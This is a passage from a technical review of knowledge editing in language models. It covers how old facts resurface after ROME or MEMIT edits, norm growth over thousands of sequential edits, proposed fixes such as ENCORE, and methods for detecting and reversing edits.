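These figures overstate how common the problem is because Xie and colleagues kept only the cases in which the added text had already brought back the old answer in a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or a third method. All three texts also name the old answer, so the model might copy it from the prompt instead of recalling it. A control in which the added text names another wrong answer would help distinguish copying from recall.

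To find the cause, they ran edited models with and without the added text and copied the stream at one token from the first run into the second. This had an effect at two places:

- **The subject's last token, in early layers.** Copying the stream here made the new answer less likely. The old answer still ranked below the new one at this token, so the added text seems to weaken the new answer here without restoring the old one.
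- **The prompt's last token, in late layers.** Copying the stream here made the old answer more likely than the new one. Particular attention blocks in these layers write the old answer into the stream.

The rank-one formula may explain the first effect. The added text changes the stream at the subject, which changes the key. If the new key q satisfies k·q = 0.6|k|², the block applies only 60 percent of the correction. Xie and colleagues do not test this explanation.

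For the second effect, Xie and colleagues removed the attention heads that most strongly favored the old answer. In Llama 3 edited with ROME, the old answer's probability fell from 57 to 36 percent, and the new answer's rose from 16 to 21 percent. The old answer was still more likely, so these heads are only part of the cause. They conclude that the heads' weights contain the old knowledge, but heads that copy names from the prompt could produce the same result.

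Copying is less likely to explain a similar result on unlearning. An automatic search found a string of text that made Llama 3.2 3B give an answer it had unlearned. Late attention heads were again involved, and removing the most important tenth of the directions they write lowered the answer's probability from 54 to 29 percent.

### Recovering old answers without naming them

Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, avoid the copying problem by using one prefix for all facts. It consists of 16 artificial token embeddings, which they trained to bring back the original answers to 1,000 edited facts. They tested it on 1,000 other edited facts without changing the model's weights. Across three models and five editing methods, the prefix restored the unedited model's top prediction for 80 percent of these facts. A version made of ordinary text restored 49 percent.

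A single prefix cannot contain the answers to 1,000 facts it was not trained on, so most of the recovered answers probably came from the model. Some may be good guesses, because the dataset has nearly 22,000 records but only 749 different answers, and the prefix could favor the common ones. A similar prefix also improved recall in unedited models by an average of 54 percent, so the prefix may make stored facts easier to recall in general rather than undo the edit. The results do not show whether the old answers come from layers the edit did not change or from information that remains in the edited layers.

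### Weights that grow with every edit

Keeping a model up to date may take thousands of edits. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100 and found that the norms of the edited matrices kept rising. The norms grew to more than ten times their original size with MEMIT and doubled with AlphaEdit.

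The edited layers then write longer updates. Before the edits, the MLP block of layer 8 accounted for about 1 percent of the summed lengths of all updates. Afterwards it accounted for 7 percent with AlphaEdit and almost 40 percent with MEMIT, and the five layers that MEMIT edited accounted for 85 percent in total. Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking". It is a form of dilution, but it comes from a few altered layers, unlike the norm growth across layers in GPT-2 XL. The longer updates help the new facts outweigh the old answers, but they also outweigh what the other layers contribute. Gupta and colleagues propose this as one reason that heavily edited models get worse at unrelated tasks.

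The rank-one formula shows when a matrix grows. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, proved that, when the covariance is the identity, each edit changes the squared norm of the matrix by exactly

(|v|² − |Wk|²) / |k|²

In the example, the squared norm of the matrix rises from 5 to 26 because the edit replaces a value of squared length 4 with one of squared length 25. The matrix grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one, and the new value may need to be longer if it has to outweigh other layers. Liu and colleagues also found that larger matrices lead to longer new values in later edits, so the norm grows roughly exponentially.

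In *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025) made 2,000 ROME edits to layer 17 of GPT-2 XL. The norm of the edited matrix rose, but the norm of the residual stream at layer 40 fell to about half. They attribute the drop to later layers writing smaller updates after the edits. The edited layer's share of the stream can therefore rise even while the stream's norm falls.

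Researchers have proposed several ways to limit the growth:

- ENCORE, from Gupta and colleagues, adds a penalty on the total change to the matrix. It also stops the search for v as soon as the new answer becomes the most likely one, because longer searches pushed its probability as high as 99 percent, compared with 39 to 52 percent for facts the models had learned in training. After 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, a combined score for editing quality was 74, compared with 50 for MEMIT, and performance on other tasks held up.
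- Liu and colleagues rescale every new value to the average length of new values in the unedited model. This raised editing success over long sequences from 52 to 89 percent on average.
- *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) protects the directions in which the original matrix is strongest, and this also slowed the growth of its norm.

These limits work, which supports the view that growing norms cause much of the damage. But new facts may still depend on dilution to override the old answers, because Liu and colleagues fix the length at that of a first edit, which may already be longer than an ordinary value.

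A single ROME edit can also ruin a model when the subject is one token at the start of the prompt. Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica, and its perplexity rose fiftyfold. The divisor in ROME's formula, kᵀC⁻¹k, was far outside its usual range, which made the change to the matrix about a thousand times larger than normal.

### Detecting and reversing edits

Large changes to a matrix are also easier to find. A ROME edit adds a multiple of the same vector to every row, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how to identify the edited layer from this pattern.

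Any matrix is a sum of rank-one parts, which singular value decomposition can order by size. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier finding that edits lie mostly in the largest parts. Deleting these parts moves the model's answers back toward the original ones, and this requires access only to the edited model.

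This does not prove that the edited matrix still contained the old fact. In the worked example, the edited matrix, with rows (0, 0) and (5, 1), has only one part. Deleting that part leaves a block that writes nothing, and the stream becomes (2, 0). The old answer returns in full because the other layers still write it, although the edited block's own copy is lost.

Deleting the largest parts also undoes edits that a developer wants to keep. Jiang and colleagues instead learn which entries within these parts belong to the unwanted edits and shrink only those. In GPT-2 XL edited with ROME, 74 percent of the model's answers for the edits they wanted to keep were the same after the reversal as before, compared with 21 percent after deleting the parts entirely. They find that the edits can be separated this way as long as there are not too many.
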